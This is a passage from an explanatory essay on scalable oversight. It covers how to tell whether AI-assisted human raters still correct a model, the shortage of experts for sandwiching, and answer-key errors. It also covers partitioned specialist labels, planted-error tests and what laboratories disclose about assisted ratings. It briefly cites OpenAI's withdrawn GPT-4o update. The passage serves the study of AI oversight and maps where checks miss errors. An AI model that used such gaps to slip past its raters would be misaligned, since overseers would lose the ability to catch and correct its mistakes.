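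That may be because they have little left to add, or because they have stopped correcting the model. Shi and colleagues give a way to tell these apart. If people and the model answer separately, the largest possible gain from choosing between their answers is the smaller of two shares: the items that only the people get right and the items that only the model gets right. In their data, that gain was 12.7 points, and a team that gains nothing when so much is available is wasting human knowledge. (A team that talks can sometimes exceed this figure by reaching answers that neither member would have found alone.)

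Suh and colleagues' results suggested that teamwork training may not matter most for checkable tasks such as math and coding. A developer might therefore find no problem on these tasks while the model gets worse at helping people write.

### When experts become scarce

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and such experts become rarer as models improve. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty possible sets of test questions for their study and often rejected one because models already scored near the maximum.

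Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. If the key is wrong on 5% of items and the model is wrong on a different 5%, half of the model's apparent errors are errors in the key.

Several specialists can sometimes replace one expert who knows everything. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses labels that rule out a wrong answer without identifying the right one. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is wrong, the specialist will rule it out one time in three. So if specialists rule out 10% of a model's answers, the model is wrong about 30% of the time, even though nobody knew the right answers. The estimate depends on specialists ruling out options correctly and without regard to the model's answer.

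Tests that use planted errors or known outcomes depend less on experts than answer keys do. Someone who deletes a counterargument knows that it is missing, even if they would never have noticed the gap. A shopper can tell whether a television has the right resolution without knowing how the chatbot chose it. These tests can still work when experts can no longer write reliable answer keys, but they only cover errors that someone thought to plant or that have visible consequences.

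### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders can test a released model with new people, but only the developer can compare assisted and unassisted ratings from its own training data. The public therefore knows only what developers report about that comparison.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in general terms that even if AI raters took over all the rating for training, human input might still train those raters and human judgments evaluate them, "as is the case today." They confirm that people check the AI raters, but don't say how often those people use AI help themselves. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew, OpenAI went further in one respect by explaining which tests had looked good and which one was missing. But that account concerned users' clicks, not assisted raters.

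A fuller disclosure might follow Arawjo's checklist for researchers who use model judges, which covers the judge's exact version and prompt, how the researchers chose items for human labeling and recruited the raters, how well the judge agreed with those raters, and which correction the researchers applied. For assisted feedback, a laboratory could add the share of ratings that people gave with help, what the assistant showed them, and how often raters with and without the assistant caught the same planted errors.
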